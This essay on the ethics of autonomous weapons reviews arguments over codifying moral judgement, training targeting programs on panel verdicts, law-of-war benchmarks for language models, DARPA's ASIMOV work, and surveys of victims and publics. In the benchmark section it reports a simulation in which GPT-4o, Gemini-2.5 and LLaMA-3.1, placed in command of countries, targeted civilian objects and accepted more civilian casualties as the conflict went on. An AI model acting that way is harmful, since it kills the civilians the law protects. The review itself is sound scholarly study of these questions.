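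Soldiers also cannot apply these rules one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Under the US Army's 1956 manual, this bans assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which few people would guess from the wording. Orders also have to fit with treaties. During counter-insurgency operations, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even ones that seemed to be collecting the wounded. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. These carried neither, but firing on them defeats the protection's purpose of getting wounded people to a doctor. However, fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier has to consider the treaty, its purpose, the order and the enemy's habits together.

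Some lawyers welcome the fact that moral judgement is hard to formalise. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double elevation*, argues for a law of war that nobody could reduce to an algorithm and that gives weight to judgement made on the spot.

### Narrow tasks and trained soldiers

Even if no list of rules captures all of morality, a weapon may not need all of it. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a limited area for enemy radars. Harpy makes no moral choices, and people set its goals. This reply does not dispute premises 1 and 2, but it rejects the further premise that the machine itself must be able to judge, because the people who choose the area and the hour do the judging.

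Don Howard, a philosopher who works on robot ethics, makes a similar point about Britain's Brimstone missile, which can pick its own targets inside an area the operator has marked out. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, Howard (2023) says the missile needs only to distinguish categories of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars. He also thinks a simple rule could have prevented the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. A drone modelled on Arkin's ethical governor, with the hospital's coordinates listed as a no-fire area, would not have fired unless a person overrode it. Someone would have to enter the coordinates, but that is much easier than writing down good judgement.

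The reply is weaker for broader tasks. Howard himself says that an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to make far more sophisticated distinctions than Brimstone does. All kinds of people come to a checkpoint, for reasons nobody can list beforehand, so McDowell's unexpected cases would come up regularly.

One might also answer that armies train soldiers with rules, and nobody concludes that soldiers can't judge. Recruits do memorise their rules of engagement and practise until the right response is automatic, but they arrive with some twenty years' experience of other people, which they use to work out what a rule is for. Schieman points out that even soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires of them.

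Recruits also learn from mistakes. When an instructor blames a recruit for shooting too early, the recruit acts differently next time, although neither of them could state the full rule he has learned. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots are certain to make mistakes, they too should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. Training of this sort is more like machine learning than conventional programming.

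### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also object that even a machine that made the right decision every time would not be making it for the right reasons.

"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" describes a hypothetical racist who longs to murder people of a certain ethnic group. When a state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he enlists. He fights in a just war and kills only lawful targets, but he kills them out of hatred. The paper also describes a sociopath who follows every rule and takes no pleasure in hurting people, but doesn't regard the harm to them as a reason against anything. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war. The paper argues that this is because acting well in war includes acting for the right reasons, an idea with a long history in just war theory.

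"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" compares autonomous weapons to sociopathic soldiers and argues that a computer cannot act for a reason. On the accounts the paper discusses, acting for a reason requires either something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of an act, or holding that fact in mind while deciding, and the paper argues that a computer can do neither. Every army lets in some sociopaths, but the paper distinguishes failing to screen out a few from adopting a policy of fighting wars with large numbers of them. It argues that deploying autonomous weapons is like adopting such a policy.

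Danaher asks how strong this objection is. He separates three kinds of mistake. The first is factual, as when a weapon takes a shovel for a rifle. The second is a bad moral judgement made with the facts right, as when it kills a cook ten minutes before an armistice. The third is a failure to carry out a good judgement, for instance by firing a second too late. Machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and timing. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine that has no moral reasons does so 5 per cent of the time. Using the soldier would then mean fifteen more wrongful attacks in every hundred, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families on the grounds that the soldier had better reasons.

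Purves and colleagues regard their objection as a strong reason against using such weapons, but they concede that other reasons can outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than an ordinary one, even though only the more capable mine would be choosing whom to kill, and doing so without the right reasons.

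The objection also assumes that the machine is the agent. If the agent is the person who activates it, as the ICRC holds, that person's reasons are the ones to examine, and they may be good. In their later article, Skerker and colleagues ask whether such worries differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. The objection seems to deserve some weight when choosing between a soldier and a machine that would do equally well, but it doesn't help a designer, since no change to the program would answer it.

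### Training a program on verdicts

Danaher also challenged premise 1. He wrote that Purves and colleagues had overlooked machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from a large set of sample cases without being given a list of moral principles.

Suppose a designer collects 10,000 descriptions of possible attacks and asks a panel of 100 people about each one: should the drone hold fire? Let x be a description and y the share of the panel that answers yes. The program is a long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and it turns each x into a score m(x) between 0 and 1. Training means changing those numbers little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the scores are from the panel's answers:

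loss = −(1/n) × sum over all n cases of [y log m(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − m(x))]

If 70 of the 100 people would spare the bather, a score of 0.7 minimizes the loss for his case. The drone then holds fire whenever the score is above a cut-off.

Nobody has written a rule about soldiers who are bathing or holding up their trousers. If training goes well, the program will also give high scores to cases that resemble the ones in which people wanted to show mercy, including some that no one on the panel imagined. This ability, which hand-written code lacks, answers a large part of McDowell's objection.

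It also shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. The finished program is a finite list of numbers, so in one sense the designer has codified the panel's judgement, but the list contains no principle that a person could read. If such a program judged well, one could say either that moral judgement was codifiable after all or that a machine doesn't need a code to judge well. The argument fails either way, unless its defenders insist that matching good judgement is different from having it. They would then be relying again on the requirement to act for the right reasons.

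The designer's choices have not gone away, however. They have moved from the code into the data.

The make-up of the panel can decide the result. Suppose 40 per cent of officers and 80 per cent of civilians would spare the bather. With a panel of 50 officers and 50 civilians, his score is 0.6, which is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the drone does not fire. With 80 officers and 20 civilians, his score is 0.48 and the drone fires. Experts disagree at least as widely about proportionality. The cut-off is also a moral choice, because at 0.1 the objections of a small minority would be enough to stop an attack.

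What the program learns also depends on which cases it is given and how they are described. A panel that reads "enemy soldier, alone, 700 yards" will give a different verdict from one that sees the same man in a bath, and the program can learn only from what the description contains. It also learns little about rare events. If ten of 100,000 training cases involve a child scout, a program that gets only those ten wrong is still right 99.99 per cent of the time. Designers can invent more such cases or give each one more weight in training. But they must then anticipate the case, which learning from examples was supposed to make unnecessary, and decide how much it should count.

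Large language models reduce the need for verdicts. They have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so a designer can give them a standard in ordinary words, such as "do not kill a soldier when nothing would be gained by it", without separate entries for the cook, the bather and the man holding up his trousers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate part of the search for exceptions to such rules. A language model takes a rule, invents a situation in which it might give the wrong answer, and uses the result to make the rule more general. Applied to "never fire at a child", the method might produce the boy with the machine gun. People would still have to decide how the amended rule should apply to him.

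Schieman doubts that any of this amounts to following the law. A program trained on lawful attacks would not learn that targeting civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn "something closely resembling that law", perhaps that targeting civilians is illegal other things being equal. He sees a vast moral difference between the two rules. He adds that trained networks do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases outside them. That was a fair description of systems a few years ago. Newer ones handle far more varied tasks, but a war is still likely to produce situations unlike anything in their training data.

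A designer can partly answer this objection by keeping the legal prohibitions as written rules and using the learned score only to cancel attacks that those rules allow. A strange score could then stop a lawful attack, but it could not permit an attack that the rules forbid. The written rules would still depend on a classifier to identify civilians, however, and that classifier is also trained on examples.

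### Howard's moral learners

Howard wants machines to learn more than verdicts. He accepts that nobody can write a rule for every contingency, and he draws on virtue ethics, which focuses on character rather than rules or consequences. Children become good through practice and correction, which make responding well a habit. Howard and his colleague Ioan Muntean propose to develop similar habits in neural networks to supplement Arkin's written rules. The result would be a "moral learner" that adapts its responses to circumstances.

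Arkin rejects this approach. He thinks a moral machine must at least be able to justify its choices, and its operator must be able to predict what it will do. A trained network is a "black box" that meets neither requirement. Howard answers that people are unpredictable too, and that they usually make up their justifications after they decide. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and he expects research on explaining the output of neural networks to help.

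The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because all drones running the same network share its learned errors. Soldiers can also learn from being punished or from seeing a comrade punished.

Howard responds to the question of whose morality the machines should learn by arguing that we value moral diversity among people because we learn from one another's differences, and should value it among robots too. In war, most states have also already agreed on the Geneva Conventions. The conventions, however, permit shooting an enemy soldier while he bathes. They can supply a standard for lawful conduct, but not the habits of mercy that a virtuous soldier has beyond the law.

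### Tests of language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several tests of whether present systems can apply the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement, and American military ethics regulations. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. Models from the same three families also took the test. A model may find its own questions easier, and the researchers tried to limit this risk by tying every question closely to its source text. Guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent. The best models averaged 95.4 per cent and the weakest 81.1 per cent. Scores were lower on moral reasoning, the treatment of prisoners, and questions that involved weighing competing values.

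These questions mostly test knowledge of the rules. In one, an attack on a significant target is likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The question doesn't test whether a model can judge if 15 deaths are excessive, which experts disagree about. Another question is about how quickly an ethics official must reply to an inquiry about a general's financial disclosure. Johns and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use. They recommend having a separate program check a model's output and refer uncertain cases to a person.

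Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on more realistic decisions in *WARBENCH*. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and discarded any that the models they could check seemed to have memorised. Two military law experts annotated each scenario. The model has to recommend a course of action in scenarios that contain legal traps, such as human shields, cultural sites, and military targets beside protected buildings. Its compliance score is the share of these traps it avoids.

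Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent, and the large open model Qwen3.5-397B 79.0 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31.0 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations. Models did better when they set out their reasoning before answering, and much worse when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to fit smaller processors.

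The test dates from March 2026, and laboratories have released stronger models since, so the top scores probably understate what models can do now. A compliance rate of 92 per cent still means eight violations for every hundred traps. All nine participants were models, so the test doesn't show how many violations human officers would have committed. The gap between large and small models matters more for weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the computer it carries.

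A model that identifies a rule correctly can also break it. GPT-4o was one of the two best models in the multiple-choice test. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, put GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in charge of countries in 90 simulated multi-turn conflicts. All three chose civilian objects as targets. LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini-2.5 0.90 times. The civilian casualties the models would accept per strike also rose, from an average of 16.5 on Drinkall's scale in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

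All three models are now old, so these rates don't show how current ones would behave. The simulation and the questionnaire also differed in many ways. Still, the comparison suggests caution in reading the other tests, because a model that picks the right option when asked about distinction may not apply it on the twelfth day of a war it is trying to win.

Open-ended questions seem harder as well. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on human rights law, a different body of law that also relies on broad standards. The models had to work through the legal issues in realistic scenarios, annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals, and propose remedies. Overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1, and scores on single tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. This was a pilot study, but it was published in August 2026, and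 its scores are far below those for multiple-choice questions.

Together, the results weaken Schieman's argument that shifting meanings and reasoning across many rules are difficult for machines. The best models can now do much of this, though not reliably enough for a weapon. The results show much less about moral judgement, because a model that recommended shooting the bather would lose no marks on any measure of compliance with IHL.

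### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding an attempt to measure ethics as well as law. The programme is called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, after the science fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. (The robot constitutions project uses the same name for its datasets but is unrelated.) DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Their task is to put numbers on how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, not to build weapons. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

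The standard is a military one. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme page defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations, and it makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. A system could therefore do well by faithfully carrying out a harsh commander's intent.

The contractors have taken different approaches. CoVar received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems* (Oxford, 2025) reports that CoVar represents each scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts and calculates a numerical rating of the ethical challenge.

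Another contractor, Kitware, helped produce the most detailed published result. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark developed with DARPA funding. It runs on a simulator made by Duality AI (2025), which had announced that it was working with Kitware on ASIMOV. The team started with five broad principles that the Pentagon's advisers had proposed for AI, such as "responsible" and "governable", and broke them down in stages into 135 things a simulator can record. One of these might be whether the drone detected a particular vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that showed it.

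Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, set by conditions such as fog, rain and altitude. The benchmark takes the difficulty from the easiest condition, so thick fog with light rain counts as easy. A system's score is the difficulty of the easiest item it passed, and its "confidence" is the share of items it passed. In the team's example, a system that passes items of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30 with full confidence. If it fails the easiest item instead, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to two thirds, so an officer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

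The team used the benchmark to test a simulated drone running a simple program that finds and reports military equipment, such as a mobile radar. They tested 215 combinations of how well hidden the targets were, how many civilians were nearby and how close those civilians were. The drone classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in the easier settings. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

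That result is useful because a commander who asked only whether the drone found its targets would have missed the problem. The drone's program was basic, though, so the test is weak evidence of what better programs could do. The results also cover only detection, classification, bystanders and mission success, and none concerns sparing a lawful target.

Writing the 135 items took a great deal of expert labour, which the team lists as a limitation. A program can learn good behaviour without a list of rules, but the team still had to write moral judgement down to test whether it had done so.

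### Checking, explaining and choosing

Compared with written rules, machine learning makes it much easier to state what a weapon should do but harder to check that the weapon will do it. Nobody can read the rule the program has learned, so testers have to rely on trials. If a program passes n independent trials without an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it would wrongly shoot fewer than one child scout in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 varied trials with child scouts and no failures. Real wars don't provide that many recorded cases, so most trials would have to be simulated, and the figure holds only if the simulations resemble the war. An enemy who studies the drone will look for situations the testers left out, and the program has to be tested again after every software update.

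After the Kabul strike, an investigator could ask the people involved why they had thought the car was a threat. A language model can also write out reasons for a recommendation, and doing so seems to improve its compliance with the law, but those reasons may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Unlike those who question soldiers, investigators can run the program again on the same data with one detail changed, such as the height of the person on the path, and see whether it still fires. This can show whether the detail affected the decision in that case, but not whether it should have.

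Testing can't settle that either. If one group of officers supplies the verdicts for training and another supplies the right answers for the test, a program that has learned the blind spots both groups share will still pass.

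## Whose judgement would be the ethical standard

A designer who worries that officers share blind spots could ask other people which attacks look wrong. Civilians who live where the weapon operates have an obvious claim to be asked, as do citizens whose government sends it, and perhaps everyone else. Researchers have questioned people in all these groups, and their answers differ from one another and sometimes from the law.

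### Civilians who had lived through attacks

In 2015 Janina Dill interviewed displaced Afghans in Kabul who had been injured or lost relatives in attacks they attributed to the international coalition. She wanted to know whether victims' judgements followed the principles behind the laws of war, even if the victims knew nothing about those laws. She began with 100 interviewees and excluded 13 (Dill, 2019, *Supplementary Information about the Collection of Interview Data*).

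The interviewees' judgements of blame largely followed the principle of distinction. Seventy thought the coalition had harmed them as a side effect of attacking fighters. Of these, 43 blamed the coalition, but 41 of the 43 also blamed the Taliban or another party. Another 24 blamed only the coalition's enemies. Fourteen interviewees thought the coalition had meant to harm them. Twelve of these blamed the coalition, six of whom blamed it alone, and none of the 14 fully absolved it. Three interviewees were unsure whether the harm was deliberate.

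Dill also asked the 70 whether the coalition could have avoided the harm by taking more care, which the law treats as a matter of precautions. Fifty-one thought it could have, and 17 thought the harm was unavoidable. Fourteen of the 51 (27 per cent) put all the blame on the other side, compared with ten of the 17 (59 per cent). Several people called the harm avoidable because they had heard that American pilots could see a needle from the air. If victims reason this way, an army that boasts about its drones' sensors can expect harsher judgement when a drone kills the wrong person.

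Proportionality was different, because most interviewees had no clear view of how much the attack had mattered to the coalition, though they did have views about the purpose of the war. Of the 77 who answered a general question, 69 said it could be legitimate to kill civilians to pursue a legitimate war aim. None could name a coalition aim they considered fully legitimate. "I would sacrifice my sons for peace, but their purpose is not peace," one said.

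In this respect the victims' views were closer to McMahan's than to the law. A program that compares expected deaths with military advantage relies on a quantity they had no opinion about and leaves out the justice of the war, which they cared about a great deal. One man had suspected that the attack was deliberate until the coalition sent a delegation that plainly regretted it. That regret was part of what made the attack seem less wrong to him, and no targeting program could have provided it because it came after the attack.

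Eighty-seven displaced people don't represent all Afghans, and only 14 of them thought the harm was deliberate. Dill also doesn't claim that beliefs about intention cause blame, since people who already resent the coalition may be more likely to think it aimed at civilians. Lyall, Blair and Imai also found that reactions to harm depended on who caused it, in a survey experiment across 204 Afghan villages that measured support indirectly so that people could answer safely. Harm by the international force reduced support for it and increased support for the Taliban, but harm by the Taliban did not similarly increase support for the international force. A standard drawn from local opinion might therefore treat the same strike differently depending on who carried it out.

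Some defenders of drones cite the preferences of the people living under them. Brian Williams argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Robert Sparrow doubts that this preference justifies anything. Those civilians had to choose between two dangers others had imposed on them, and choosing the smaller one is not consent. Their preference is still a good reason to use the less destructive method if an attack is going to happen anyway.

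### A pilot and a machine with the same choice

People far from a war judge it without having suffered from it, and they may apply different standards to soldiers and machines. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this with a dilemma adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing that a missile strike would stop. The military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but it may kill a child.

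In the first experiment, 720 online participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who denied, when explaining their answers, that a machine could make a moral decision, so the results describe only people who accepted that premise.

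| Decision | Called it wrong when the pilot decided | Called it wrong when a machine decided |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 15% | 28% |
| Cancel | 26% | 20% |

In two further experiments, with 549 and 556 participants, Malle and colleagues first asked what the pilot or machine should do. About 83 per cent favoured a launch by the pilot, 83 per cent by the AI and 80 per cent by the drone. Participants wanted the same act from each, rather than more caution from the machines, and treated them differently only when assigning blame.

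The researchers' explanation is that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, so orders partly excuse him if he launches and make him look worse if he refuses. In the third experiment, participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching. When commanders had given him full authority to decide, the gap shrank to 8.5 points, though the change fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

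These results suggest that public opinion doesn't always reward mercy. Most participants wanted the missile launched, and they blamed the pilot more for holding back. But the child in that scenario was a bystander to an imminent bombing, so the results don't show that participants would have wanted anyone to shoot the girl with the goats.

The experiments also show that the wording of a question could change what a program learns from the answers. If a designer asks people what the drone should do, the program learns to launch. If the designer asks how much blame each choice deserves, the preference for launching may largely disappear, because participants in the first experiment blamed the machines about equally for either decision.

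### Objecting to the attack or to the machine

Suppose a drone kills a bathing soldier and an observer calls it wrong. She might think nobody should have killed him, whether with a drone or a rifle. Or she might accept a person shooting him and object only because a machine selected him. A designer can meet the first objection by programming the drone to spare bathers, but no list of protected people can meet the second, because that objection applies to everyone the drone kills.

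Researchers can isolate the second objection by keeping the attack the same and changing the weapon. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) described to Americans a strike that killed civilians, and varied the weapon's autonomy. As autonomy increased, participants approved of the strike less and considered it less ethical. They blamed the commanders and operators just as much whichever weapon was used, so they did not think the machine took over anyone's responsibility.

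The same three researchers then tested how firm this dislike was. In *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander wanted to destroy a suspected training camp in a village and could send either a drone flown by a remote pilot or an autonomous one. Given no further information, 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

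Other participants learned how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong person, the odds rose another tenfold. These ratios imply that support rose from 7 per cent to about 13 per cent and then to roughly 60 per cent. A larger advantage in accuracy added little support, so a sizeable minority preferred the human pilot even if that meant more mistakes.

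Much of the initial dislike therefore seems to come from a belief that the autonomous drone would make more errors. In a separate survey, 300 people who read the version without figures guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted drone about 37 per cent. Telling participants that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice. However, the main question offered only the two drones, so it did not measure whether people thought the commander should attack the village at all.

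People in other countries seem to react similarly. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks moved opinion in much the same way in all four. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

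A larger survey suggests that some objection to the machine itself is widespread. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country. People who believed on principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept it. Belief that AI benefits society had the opposite association, and it was about four times as strong. Many people may therefore be reporting how they feel about AI in general, which could change for reasons unrelated to war.

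### Sparrow on respect

Sparrow tries to give a good reason for wanting a human pilot, even one who makes more mistakes than a machine. He begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that an attacker must treat even an enemy as a person, which requires some relationship between the two. A machine can't have that relationship with anyone, but Sparrow thinks the commander who launches it perhaps can, since an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know whom she will kill either.

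Sparrow asks what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for his humanity. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, and their views change, while the duty to respect the enemy stays the same. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill someone is similarly disrespectful because most people understand it that way. He concedes that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty against the weapons.

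If he is right, public revulsion helps make the act wrong, and isn't only evidence that it was wrong already. A gesture becomes an insult in much the same way, because people take it as one.

The survey evidence only partly supports Sparrow. In another part of *Algorithmic Aversion*, 1,037 Americans compared the two drones. Forty-one per cent thought it less ethical for the computer program to kill someone than for the pilot to do it, but 71 per cent saw no difference for human dignity. "Dignity" may be the wrong word for a questionnaire. One participant in the main experiment wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", which is close to Sparrow's view.

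Sparrow's argument also leaves open whose convention of respect counts. The First Geneva Convention requires armies to bury enemy dead according to the rites of the dead soldiers' own religion where possible. By analogy, the people to ask about autonomous weapons would be the soldiers and civilians they might kill, rather than the public of the country that launches them. On Sparrow's account, the disrespect would also fade if people grew used to these weapons, as they have to long-range missiles, even though the weapons would kill in the same way as before.

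Leveringhaus is more suspicious of revulsion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019, and Leveringhaus objected that such statements may rely on a "Yuck factor". People can be disgusted by harmless things and untroubled by serious wrongs. He adds that even real repugnance would not show that the law should ban something.

That warning is strongest when the revulsion depends on a belief that could be false. Someone who rejects the autonomous drone because she thinks it will hit more civilians loses her objection if it hits fewer. The warning is weaker against Sparrow, because people can't be mistaken about a convention that their widely shared reaction helps to create. A survey could still show that fewer people share the reaction than he supposes.

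### Evidence, legitimacy or bias

Campaigners treat public reaction as evidence that autonomous weapons are wrong, often citing the Martens clause. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) presented a survey in 26 countries as a reason for governments to keep humans in control of force. The political scientist Michael Horowitz is more cautious. His *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) praised an earlier survey by Charli Carpenter that found about 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons. But his own experiment found that opposition weakened considerably when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives.

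A reaction is better evidence if people with different interests share it and if irrelevant details don't change it. The belief that deliberately harming civilians is worse than harming them as a side effect meets these conditions fairly well. Afghans who had every reason to condemn the coalition for either kind of harm still drew the distinction. A general dislike of autonomous drones meets them less well, because one sentence about error rates can reverse it.

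An army that needs local cooperation or support at home also has a practical reason to avoid attacks that people hate, even if those people are mistaken about right and wrong. Lushenko (2022) studies legitimacy as what people accept, separate from whether a strike is lawful. He notes that France and the United States have both carried out drone strikes in Africa, with the same type of drone, against the same threat and with similar results, including civilian casualties. The public still seems to see the French strikes as more legitimate.

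An army can gain legitimacy by keeping its attacks out of sight. According to Lushenko, French strikes receive 60 per cent less media coverage than American ones. If a designer aimed only to avoid attacks that look wrong, a strike on a cook ten minutes before an armistice would be acceptable as long as nobody filmed it.

Others dismiss the reaction as bias. In medicine and law, people often prefer a human expert even where an algorithm does better, and they forgive human errors more readily than a machine's. The participants who guessed at 55 and 37 per cent error rates had no data to go on. But calling a judgement biased assumes that it has a correct answer. Researchers can check people's estimates of a drone's accuracy by counting how often each drone hits a civilian, but counting could not show whether Orwell was biased when he spared the man holding up his trousers.

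Disagreement about a strike doesn't show that moral questions about war have no right answers. People may disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts, different loyalties or different principles. Better information can settle disagreements about facts, and a designer has good reason to discount those that come from loyalty. Differences in principle are harder to resolve, because a designer who discounts one group's principles has to rely on another's.

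### What averaging does

Polling everyone and averaging the answers does not avoid that choice, because giving every country the same weight and giving every person the same weight are both defensible and produce different averages. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports the 2018 poll that Human Rights Watch cited, in which 61 per cent of respondents opposed using the weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. But in India 50 per cent supported it and 37 per cent opposed it, and in Israel 41 per cent took each side. The poll had 576 respondents in India and 501 in Peru, although India has about forty times as many people.

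A defence ministry that consulted only its own citizens would still have to combine opposing views. Jungherr and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in support for military AI was between people in the same country, and only about 5 per cent was between countries.

Averaging can also produce a standard that nobody holds. Suppose a drone finds unarmed scouts directing an attack on troops, which makes them all lawful targets. Some are adults and some are fourteen-year-olds. Some volunteered, and fighters forced the others to go. A designer asks a panel of three equal groups whether the drone should hold its fire.

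The first group would spare every child and no adult, because it thinks children are too young to answer for what they do in war. The second would spare anyone fighters had forced to scout, whatever their age. The third would spare nobody, because it thinks the enemy would send whoever was exempt.

| Scout | First group | Second group | Third group | Share who would hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
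| Forced child | Spare | Spare | Fire | 67% |
| Willing child | Spare | Fire | Fire | 33% |
| Forced adult | Fire | Spare | Fire | 33% |
| Willing adult | Fire | Fire | Fire | 0% |

A program trained on these verdicts would learn the shares in the last column. If it holds fire only when the share is above one half, it spares forced children and shoots everyone else. All three groups reject that policy. The first objects that the drone kills children who volunteered, the second that it kills adults who had no choice, and the third that it gives the enemy a reason to force children to scout.

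The panel might still accept the result as a fair way to settle a dispute, as voters accept laws they voted against, although the scouts had no vote. That would be a reason to respect the procedure, but nobody on the panel could explain to a dead volunteer's parents why the child next to him, who was forced to join, deserved to live and he did not.

Moving the cut-off doesn't help much. At 30 per cent, the drone spares everyone except willing adults, which again matches no group's view. The program's decisions match the view of at least one of the three groups only when the cut-off is above 67 per cent, and the drone then fires on all four scouts.

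## What designers and governments do instead

No designer has a complete account of when a machine should spare a lawful target, and armies are fielding autonomous weapons without such an account. An army could require machines to follow only the law, program only the clearest prohibitions, or limit where the machines operate and what they attack. It could also have a human decide on every attack on people. Many campaigners want a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons from targeting people.

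### Breaking the law less often than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could break the law of war less often than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. His evidence included a 2006 survey of more than 1,700 American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by a US Army mental health team. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

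Arkin expected robots to do better than humans because they have no anger and don't need to shoot first to protect themselves. He also thought they would avoid the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. His example was the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing.

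The survey supports only part of this comparison. It measured attitudes and admitted mistreatment, but not how often troops killed unlawfully, and it did not cover machines. It also concerned deliberate misconduct, whereas a drone's unlawful attacks are more likely to result from errors, such as mistaking a road crew for bombers. To test Arkin's claim, researchers would need error rates for soldiers and machines in the same situations. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the standard.

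In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) ask how many mistakes by a robot would be tolerable. They were replying to Robert Sparrow, who imagined a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. Sparrow thought nobody could fairly stand trial for this, because the designers couldn't predict what the robot would learn, the commander didn't order the attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller answer that people who deploy a robot that isn't competent to use its weapons are responsible for the killings that follow, just as people who give weapons to children are.

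Some writers compare robots to bridges. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources needed elsewhere. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For a robot, it might allow one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants.

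Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using armed robots, because civilians don't choose to live near them the way drivers choose to use a bridge. A civilian's risk of being wrongly killed by a force that includes robots must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and it must also be as low as technology allows.

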